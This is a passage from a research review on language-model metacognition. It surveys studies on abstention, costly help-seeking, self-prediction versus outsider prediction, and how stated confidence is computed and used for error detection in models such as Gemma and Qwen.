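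A constant tendency to abstain can't explain this, but one that grows stronger on every question as the stated threshold rises could. Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that worked best at the highest threshold.

The best evidence against a simple contest between answers comes from the models' stated confidence. In a separate run, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. This rating was worse than the token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, yet it helped predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for those probabilities. Something beyond the strength of the answers therefore seems to affect the decision to abstain. It could be an evaluation of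 the answer or a learned caution about certain kinds of question, which would both lower the rating and encourage abstention.

### Committing to an answer already given

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) offered the opt-out only after the model had answered. The model answers a question and, in a separate step, rates its confidence. It is told only afterward that it can either commit to the answer, which goes to an imaginary user, or replace it with "I don't know". As with the monkeys that bet tokens on their answers, the opt-out no longer competes with possible answers.

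The study tested eight models, including four that reason in writing. All of them abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by between 3 and 26 percentage points depending on the model and the questions. Their stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they later abstained than of whether their answers were correct, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.16. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

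A gap like this can arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence drops below some cutoff. Its confidence then predicts abstention almost perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with the token probabilities in the four models that don't reason in writing. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). It reflected a readiness to stand by the answer, largely regardless of whether the answer was right.

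In Gemma 4 31B, the later choice was largely settled before the prompt offered it. A probe trained on the hidden states just after the answer predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but a similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROC for the choice was 0.68. Features of the question therefore made some choices predictable, but most of the predictive signal appeared only after the model answered.

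Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with a vector for stated confidence, after removing the component it shared with a vector for token-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence reduced it only slightly, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The answer was already fixed in the prompt, so weak competing answers can't explain this effect, though they might explain the earlier steering result.

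Other first-order explanations remain possible. The model rereads its answer before it commits, so it may be judging whether the question and answer go together, as any other reader could. The models that reason in writing also see their own reasoning, including its hesitations. A signal that correlates more closely with commitment than with correctness fits Carruthers's idea of risk appraisal quite well, since it seems to concern whether an action is worth taking.

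Two benchmarks have used choices of this kind to compare larger groups of models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) gave 20 models 524 items and, after each answer, asked them whether to withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Some models kept nearly every answer, some withdrew nearly every answer, and others withdrew mainly their wrong ones. The more accurate models tended to be less selective about which answers they withdrew. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 models and 460 people and likewise found that accuracy did not predict metacognition and that highly accurate models often approved their own errors.

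The choice of response can affect such rankings. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew its answer and bet on it on 32.6% of items, and on 37.1% of the items it answered correctly. Its bets did not measure confidence because it always bet. The battery's main score, the difference in withdrawal rates between wrong and right answers, also pools items of different difficulty, so a model could score well just by recognising hard items.

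### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

If models opt out by appraising risks, they should stop doing so when it is certain to cost them points. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested this by letting models answer a question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer earned one point from either source and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting cost a fixed fee *f* and a waiting cost *w*. If *a* is the expert's accuracy and *p* is the model's chance of being right, the model should consult only when

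*a* − *f* − *w* > *p*.

If the expert is right 80% of the time, there is no fee and the waiting cost is 0.1 points, a model should ask for help whenever it is less than 70% confident. If the waiting cost is 1.5 points, the model should never ask, because it would end up with at most −0.5 points even when the expert is right, whereas it would score zero by answering wrongly itself.

All seven open models in the main experiment still asked for help at this highest cost, on between 21% and 94% of trials. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 16 clearly asked more than half the time. Four of the seven main models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often when help carried a waiting cost of 0.1 than when it was free. The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect. When it rose from 60% to 95%, with no costs, requests changed by between −4 and +6 points, although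 the models' confidence implied a rise of 42 to 72 points.

All seven models did ask for help more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions on which they were least confident, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth on which they were most confident. A learned habit of asking for help when the answer is doubtful would explain this pattern better than risk appraisal does, since the consequences had so little effect on their choices.

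The models may also have had trouble with the calculation. In a purely numerical version of the task, they could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when they had to work from accuracies and costs, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, that share rose to between 83% and nearly 100%.

In another test, You and colleagues had eight models either answer trivia questions or consult a larger model, and compared their choices with those of an external program that applied the formula above. When the program used each model's stated confidence as *p*, it scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the model did. It did at least as well when it used the model's average accuracy on earlier questions instead of its stated confidence.

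## Whether a model predicts its own accuracy better than an outsider can

In the last experiment by You and colleagues, a program given only a model's average accuracy made good decisions about when to ask for help. The program was an outsider because it had no access to the model's internal states. Researchers can also use a much better informed outsider, a second language model that reads the same questions, learns from examples which ones the first model got right, and predicts whether that model will get new ones right.

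If the second model predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, object-level cues are enough to explain the first model's performance. Both models have access to the question's topic, wording and obscurity, and to the record of past results. If the first model predicts better, it probably has information that the second model lacks. Because the second model is a language model, it can also pick up cues that nobody has named, which Ackerman's statistical controls could not remove, and it is a stronger baseline than Seo and colleagues' small text encoder.

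### Early self-prediction experiments

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished two questions to ask a model. The first is whether a proposed answer is true, which is a question about the world even if the model wrote the answer. The second, asked before the model has proposed an answer, is whether it will answer correctly. The answer to this second question depends on the model, since different models know different things.

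To train a model on the second question, they had it answer each of many trivia questions 30 times and counted the right answers. They then added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, this output separated new trivia questions that the model knew from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.864. It also predicted success at other tasks, though mostly less well than after training on several kinds of task:

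| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |

A model trained to predict its accuracy on trivia can also predict its accuracy on arithmetic, so it has learned more than a list of difficult trivia topics. But the high score for arithmetic doesn't require self-knowledge, because anyone can see that a long multiplication is harder than a short one. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their model might be learning how hard a question is in general, so they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. The researchers also trained each model on the record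 of what the other knew, and found that models generalised slightly better when trained on their own record.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) mainly tested whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can, but the models predicted behaviour, not accuracy. A typical question asked for the second character of the model's reply to a certain prompt, or whether the reply would be an even number. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70B on 30,000 questions about its own replies, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's replies.

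On tasks outside the training set, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's replies correctly 36.6% of the time. If one model had just been the better predictor, it would have been more accurate on both sets of replies. More data would not have let GPT-4o match Llama at predicting Llama's replies either, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

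Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which altered how it answered other prompts. This fine-tuning included no new questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

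The advantage did not appear on every task. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded through self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might arrive at "Fuji" partway through its layers and then extract the "u". This would explain why self-prediction failed for long replies, since a model can't work out a whole story in one pass through the network. It would also make a model's advantage in predicting itself less remarkable. Llama could complete the phrase as usual and report a letter of the result, without thinking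 about itself. GPT-4o would be worse at predicting Llama's answer only because it tends to complete the phrase differently.

A model could predict the second letter of its answer by simulating the answer. Accuracy is harder to predict this way because it also depends on the world. The simulation would give the model the answer and perhaps its probability, which the model could report as its confidence.

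### Outsiders that closely resemble the model

GPT-4o and Llama differ in much more than their access to Llama's states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that models tend to predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. A woman may predict her own choices better than a stranger can, but if her twin sister predicts them equally well, the woman may be relying on what the twins have in common.

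They tested this with 21 open models, without fine-tuning them. The first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured a model's preference directly by taking the difference between the log-probabilities it gave to the two sentences. They also asked the model about the sentences, for instance which was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

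Most stated preferences were correct, so the models could follow the instructions. But the correlations between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of a very similar model. After controlling for how similar two models' direct preferences were, Song and colleagues found no additional correlation when the stated and direct preferences came from the same model.

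A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result. It included random sequences of words, which have no correct continuation, so two models could not agree on them just because both had the right answer.

These findings are evidence against privileged access to linguistic preferences, but they are weaker evidence about accuracy. The low correlations also made any self-advantage hard to detect. The statistical control assumes that the effect of similarity stays linear up to the point where a model is compared with itself, although the near-twins make this assumption less important.

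The findings are also compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. Training may create an ability that models otherwise lack. But GPT-4o was not nearly identical to Llama, so the advantage in that experiment could still come from the predictor's similarity to the model it predicts. A better outsider would be another version of Llama that started from different random numbers and was trained on the first one's replies.

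### When the outsider knows more

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's accuracy on questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. In one version the predictor received only the question, and in the other it also received the target model's reply.

| Predictor and target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with the reply | AUROC, with the reply |
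|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the reply was available, Qwen judged whether Llama's answers were correct more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. Qwen could work out its own answer and check whether Llama's matched. This version of the test therefore depends heavily on knowledge of the world, as does the first of Kadavath's two questions.

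A model is also at a disadvantage when judging its own answers, because whatever led it to a wrong answer will tend to make that answer look right on rereading. In a separate test without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best of five predictors for all five target models. But its AUROC was lowest for its own answers, at 0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 for the other four models' answers.

The question-only version is a fairer test of self-knowledge, because the predictor has no reply to check. Here the predictors' accuracies for each target were almost equal, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because a predictor that always said "correct" would have scored about 78% for Llama and 84% for Qwen, roughly what the trained predictors achieved.

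The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen is a better predictor in general, but we can cancel this out by comparing the average of the two self-prediction cases with the average of the two cross-prediction cases. With the question only, self-prediction is slightly better, at 0.755 against about 0.743. With the reply, it is worse, at 0.813 against about 0.830. The test set had about 3,500 questions, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage for self-prediction but can't rule out a small one.

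Xiao and colleagues propose that past results matter more than introspection for predicting a model's accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including the models' replies. It then judged answers from Llama3.1-8B with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. It also judged its own answers better after training on all eight records (0.867) than after training on its own alone (0.835).

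Part of this gain may come from having eight times as many examples. But the eight-model version reached an AUROC of 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model it had no record of, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record reached 0.853. Much of what the small model learned must therefore have been a general skill at judging answers, not knowledge of particular models.

### How agreement between models can hide private information

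Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can miss private information because language models tend to fail on the same questions. They tested this in four steps:

1. Three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answered questions from three factual datasets and two maths datasets.
2. For each question, the researchers recorded every model's hidden states at the last token of the question, before it had written any of its answer.
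3. They chose one model as the target and trained several probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. The self-probe used the target's own hidden states, and the external probes used those of other models.
4. They compared the probes' AUROCs on all the test questions, and then only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On the full set of maths questions, the self-probes had no advantage. On the full set of factual questions, the external probes were about as good as the self-probes for two of the three models. But the models in a pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

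Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and on 800 of them both are right or both are wrong. The wording of the questions doesn't indicate their difficulty. Each model has an internal signal of whether its own answer is correct. This signal is accurate 77% of the time in A and 95% of the time in B, whether or not the two models have the same result.

A probe on A's hidden states predicts A's success 77% of the time. A probe on B's hidden states can detect only B's success, but this is usually the same as A's. It predicts A's result correctly if B's signal is right and the models agree, or if B's signal is wrong and they disagree:

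0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

Both signals are entirely private, but because the two probes tie, a researcher might conclude that neither model has private information. But on the 200 questions where the models disagree, the probe on A is still right 77% of the time, while the probe on B is right only 5%.

The researcher must not train new probes on those 200 questions, because A fails whenever B succeeds on them. A probe on B could learn to reverse B's signal and would then be right about A 95% of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore train their probes on all kinds of questions and restrict only the test questions.

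### A small advantage for facts and none for maths

On the questions where the models disagreed, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in maths. Ashuach and colleagues report the factual advantage as about 5%, measured as a share of the gap between the external probe's score and a perfect score. In AUROC, the advantage is only 0.02 or 0.03. The table shows the differences after they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another source for external probes. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

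| Target model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |

The published percentages also imply that the self-probes' AUROCs on these factual questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57. These are averages over layers, including early layers where no probe does well. In the best layers the advantage was larger, up to 0.081. Even so, the private signal is much weaker than in the example.

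Testing only on disagreements also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. In the example, the probe on B scored 5% because B's private signal pointed the wrong way. Even a probe on A that was guessing would have scored higher. An advantage on these questions therefore shows that at least one of the two models has private information, but that model need not be the target.

A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping all the questions, not just the disagreements, and checking whether adding the model's own signal improves on the outsider's prediction. In the example, each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting A's success. When both signals predict success, A is right 92% of the time, and when they conflict it is right half the time. Together they reach an AUROC of about 0.87, which shows that A has private information. Kirin's experiments on a looped model used this approach, with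 token probabilities and question features in place of the outsider.

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects each model's retrieval of its own memories, which builds up over the layers. They also reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. For the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from how familiar the model is with the people and things in the question.

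The maths result may be explained by the length of the working rather than by self-knowledge. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for a maths problem but only 32 tokens for a factual answer. At the end of a maths question, it may not yet be determined whether the model will make a slip 500 tokens later. The model could still develop a private signal about its accuracy as it works.

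### Ten models trained on their own results

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* asks what a model learns from such training. Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and output consistency as

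1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ highest possible entropy).

This puts consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the number of options.

Before training, the models stated their confidence as a percentage, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a probe at the end of the network measured their confidence, and the correlation on new topics was 0.73. The training and the way of measuring confidence both changed, so some of the improvement may come from reading the network directly instead of relying on what the model writes.

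What the trained confidence followed depended on how close the new questions were to the training questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| Questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, which the probe had not seen in training, although the training questions had included harder multiplications and additions and subtractions with one-digit numbers. The medical test covered subjects such as ophthalmology, which had less in common with the training topics. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their success in science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, confidence followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as questions became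 less like those in training.

The paper interprets accuracy tracking as third-person metacognition and consistency tracking as first-person metacognition. The third-person kind relies on what a model has learned from its past results, which helps little with unfamiliar kinds of question. The first-person signal is available for any question, which would explain why it appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects.

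The first-person signal can't detect errors that the model holds confidently. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 91%, 3%, 3% and 3%. Its consistency is about 0.71 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 91% if the first option is correct and 3% if it isn't. If the first option turns out to be correct on 80% of such questions, the best prediction from consistency alone is

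0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.73.

The model should therefore predict 73% accuracy every time, which is far too high for questions where it firmly prefers a wrong option. Qwen3.5-9B made this kind of mistake on the medical questions. It strongly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where its real accuracy was close to zero, and never predicted less than 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

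Better training on the same signal would not solve this. A model can absorb a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one, and its internal states may not distinguish the two. Third-person knowledge could help if the model had learned that it often makes mistakes on a topic. An outsider with different beliefs could also help, as Qwen did when it judged Llama's replies.

The evidence is weaker for the label "first-person" than for the correlations. The study did not compare the models' predictions with an outsider's, and another model might also predict which questions the target is uncertain about. The training also changed the models so much that they could no longer answer questions, so each predictor was an altered copy of the model whose accuracy it predicted.

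Some evidence suggests that the predictor did not rely only on the final logits. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, but the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared. To test the label, one could train a second model to predict the first model's consistency and test it on new subjects.

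### Self-knowledge that an outsider can share

Equal performance shows that public cues are enough to predict a model's success, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them. Two predictors can get the same score while making different mistakes, as the probes on A and B did.

Other people can know some of what we know about ourselves. A man may feel too tired to concentrate, and his wife may see it in his face. His feeling is still about himself, however accurate her judgment is. The same is true of the history student and her teacher.

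Under Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, a model that reports being bad at three-digit multiplication isn't introspecting if it has received a lot of negative feedback about it, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the feedback. This is a reasonable definition of introspection. But if metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition, a model could have it and still predict its own accuracy no better than an outsider.

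The outsider most similar to a model would be an exact copy, which could predict the model's success exactly as well as the model itself could because it would carry out the same computation. The model would therefore show no advantage over the copy, whatever it represented about itself. This makes it difficult to choose an outsider for an experiment. One that differs greatly from the model may predict less accurately because of those differences, while one that closely resembles it may share the signals that the experiment is meant to detect.

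### Private information that is not about the self

An advantage over outsiders is also weak evidence of self-representation. Suppose one model strongly associates the moon Larissa with Neptune, and another does so only faintly. When both read a question about which planet Larissa orbits, a probe on the first model's hidden states could predict that the first model is likely to answer correctly, while a probe on the second model's states might not. The information is private to the first model, but it is about a moon and a planet, so the model doesn't need to represent that it remembers anything.

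The factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found fits this description well, particularly if it comes from memory retrieval. The first-order explanation that Carruthers gives for Hampton's monkeys could then apply to it too.

Closer controls would not remove this explanation. Researchers could use the two copies of one model described earlier, each trained on different invented facts, and have each copy predict both its own success and the other's. The copies would share nearly all their habits, so differences in habits could hardly explain why each copy predicted its own success better. But each copy would have stronger memories of its own facts, and these alone could produce the advantage.

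To rule out memory strength as the explanation, a test would need questions on which the model's memories are strong but usually wrong. Suppose a model has firm but mostly wrong beliefs about the dates of medieval battles, and it reports low confidence in them even though its answer probabilities remain high. Its reported confidence would then depend on something other than the strength of its memories, and might well represent how reliable they are. But if the model had learned this from its past results, an outsider with the same results could predict its accuracy equally well.

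## Whether confidence is computed separately from the answer

A language model's stated confidence in an answer, such as 80%, might be a first-order readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. It might instead come from a second-order evaluation of the finished answer, which uses signals at least partly independent of those probabilities.

### What a system with one signal cannot do

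Suppose a model has to say whether the moon Larissa orbits Neptune or Uranus. It gives Neptune 70% and Uranus 30%, and writes "Neptune". If it then checks this answer using only the same two numbers, it will still favour Neptune. It can report some doubt, but it has no basis for concluding that it should have written "Uranus".

Suppose a separate check then finds evidence that is five times as likely if "Neptune" is wrong as if it is right. The odds on Neptune fall from 7:3 to 7:15, a probability of about 32%, which is a reason to reject the answer the model just preferred.

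Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, conclude that a purely first-order system cannot detect its own errors. This holds for a choice between two one-word answers, but not necessarily for open questions. If a model's best answer has a probability of only 30%, that probability already implies that the answer is probably wrong. A model that picks the most probable token at each step can also miss its own most probable answer. For example, it might give "John" 40% and "Madison" 35%, write "John", and then split evenly between "Adams" and "Jay". Each full name then has a probability of only 20%, so rechecking the full answers with the same probabilities would favour "Madison".

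A safer prediction is that if stated confidence is only a readout of the token probabilities, it should not help predict which answers a language model rejects once the researcher controls for those probabilities. If it does help, the language model has more than one signal. The postdecisional model, in which a subject changes its mind because more evidence has arrived, could still explain this result, since a language model that rereads its answer in a new prompt also processes the question again.

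Token probabilities can explain a good deal of apparent metacognition without any separate evaluation of the answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions about simple images, such as which of two patches had more contrast. They measured confidence as the gap between the logits of the two answers. Among images of equal difficulty, Qwen was more accurate when the gap was larger. When told to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right, it withheld 87.7% of its answers and was right on 99.95% of the rest. This was far too cautious, because 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. Still, the logit gap was a better predictor of which answers it withheld than the contrast was (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796).

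The same pattern appeared when Qwen compared the populations of two cities, which requires memory instead of vision. For simple choices like these, the signal that determines the answer can also be used as a measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether it represents the probability of being correct or only the strength of the evidence, since either would produce the same results.

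### Where Gemma's stated confidence forms

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran's team at Google DeepMind traced stated confidence through the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Gemma first answered trivia questions, getting 77.4% right. A new prompt then showed it each question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model's next token began the rating.

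The hidden state at any token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so at the line break Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. The team therefore compared two hypotheses about when the model computes its confidence. On the "just-in-time" hypothesis, it does so at the final colon by attending to the question and answer. On the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, it has already evaluated the answer by the line break and retrieves the result later.

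The researchers first built a steering vector for high confidence from 25 trials with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not simply encode whether the answer was right. Adding the vector at the line break raised the ratings on 200 other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, steering had no effect.

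Patching tests whether one hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour. On 200 trials with high ratings, the team replaced the answer's tokens with an average of other answers, which lowered the rating to the lowest class. They then put back the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring the state at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. Restoring the state at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, since the model computes the rating from that state.

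Noising tests whether a state is needed. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Over 400 test trials, this partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Doing the same at the final colon disrupted them from about layer 30.

These results could also arise if the line break stored the content of the answer and the model later worked out a rating from it. To check this, the team moved the line break's hidden state from one trial into another with a different question and an answer of similar length. They ran 400 trials for each combination of high-confidence and low-confidence donors and recipients. Moving a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. The shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than the disruption caused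 by swaps between trials with similar ratings. The state therefore carries information about confidence that affects the rating even when the answer is different.

Finally, they traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a token collects information from earlier ones. They used 500 trials and a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Connection cut | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
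|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as for an irrelevant connection | None |
| Line break to answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to line break | About 21% | 30–36 |

This is good evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis and for a path from the answer through the line break to the final colon. But it isn't the only path. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the final colon off from the line break had no more effect than the control, perhaps because tokens in between relayed the information. Stopping all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% still changed.

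The team found similar results with a 0-to-100 scale, with maths and exam questions, and with Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at its line break, but noising there had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### Is the signal independent of token probabilities?

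A stored signal could still be just a summary of the token probabilities. The researchers tested this on 3,000 trials by predicting Gemma's stated confidence from the answer's log-probabilities, from the hidden state at the line break, and from both. The unique contribution of the hidden state is

*R*²(both) − *R*²(log-probabilities alone),

where *R*² is the share of variation in stated confidence that a prediction explains. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including their mean, minimum and variance, together explained 10.0%. The hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

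The 10% probably understates what a first-order account could explain, because all six summaries describe only the answer Gemma gave and not the alternatives. An answer with a probability of 40% should inspire less confidence when one alternative has 39% than when 60 alternatives have 1% each. Still, Gemma's ratings in two separate runs shared about 40% of their variation, so they were fairly stable, and the log-probabilities did not explain most of that shared variation.

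The team also intervened at the last token before the answer, whose final hidden state determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and noising there had no effect on the rating. If the rating were a simple readout of the signal used to choose the answer, at least some of these changes should have affected it.

Kumaran's earlier paper on abstention, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, seems to conflict with this because it treats stated confidence and token probabilities as two partial readouts of a richer signal at the last token *before* the answer. But that experiment used multiple-choice questions, so the model could evaluate the possible answers in the prompt before choosing one. In the trivia task, Gemma had no answer to evaluate until it had written one.

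*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which simple probes predicted, before a model began to answer, whether its answer would be correct. But Kumaran found that in Gemma 4 such a probe was almost at chance at the end of the question (AUROC 0.53) and did better only after the answer. Timing alone wouldn't show whether confidence is computed separately from the answer, since a model could evaluate candidate answers early or summarise its token probabilities late.

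A more serious challenge is that the separate signal may carry little information about correctness. The verbal-confidence paper describes it as a rich evaluation of answer quality, but in Kumaran's later study of commitment, the part of stated confidence not shared with token probabilities barely predicted correctness. In eight combinations of model and question set, token probabilities accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, while stated confidence typically added about 2%. In Gemma 4, the direction in the hidden states that predicted commitment was almost at right angles to the one that predicted correctness. Trials also fell into two clusters along the commitment direction, and the smaller cluster contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% of answers that Gemma later withheld. This pattern looks more like a decision already made than a graded estimate of quality.

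The evidence that stated confidence has its own source is therefore stronger than the evidence that this source carries more information about whether the answer is correct. Researchers disagree about which measure performs better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on how they compare the measures, even for identical answers.

Gemma 3 27B may also be unrepresentative. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.565, barely above chance, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.806. Gemma did better on trivia, at about 0.71. Models that give better confidence reports may produce them through a different mechanism.

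### Detecting and correcting errors

The error-detection study tested the single-signal prediction more directly. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning and rated its confidence. A new prompt then showed it each question with its answer, labelled "Your answer", and asked whether the answer was correct. A final prompt asked what it believed the right answer to be. Gemma always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause it to reject or improve an answer.

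Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but rejected only about 31% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Gemma can therefore reject answers that it has just preferred.

Token probabilities only partly predicted which answers the model rejected (AUROC 0.668), and adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.832. Among wrong answers, token probabilities did no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737, which a pure readout of token probabilities could not produce.

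The model's stated confidence and its yes-or-no verdict are both judgments of the same answer. Their agreement suggests that they share a source other than the token probabilities, but it doesn't show that this source is accurate. Stated confidence predicted whether the original answer was correct slightly less well than the token probabilities did (0.74 against 0.76).

Kumaran and colleagues also predicted that the hidden state at the line break would be more informative than anything the model reported. They trained probes on this hidden state and compared them with a combination of other measures, such as token probabilities and stated confidence. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

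| What the probe predicts | Model and task | AUROC of the other measures | AUROC of the line-break probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model rejects its answer | Gemma, trivia | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | Gemma, trivia | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | Gemma, trivia | 0.475 | 0.614 |
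| Whether a changed answer is now right | Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | Gemma, MNLI | 0.512 | 0.862 |

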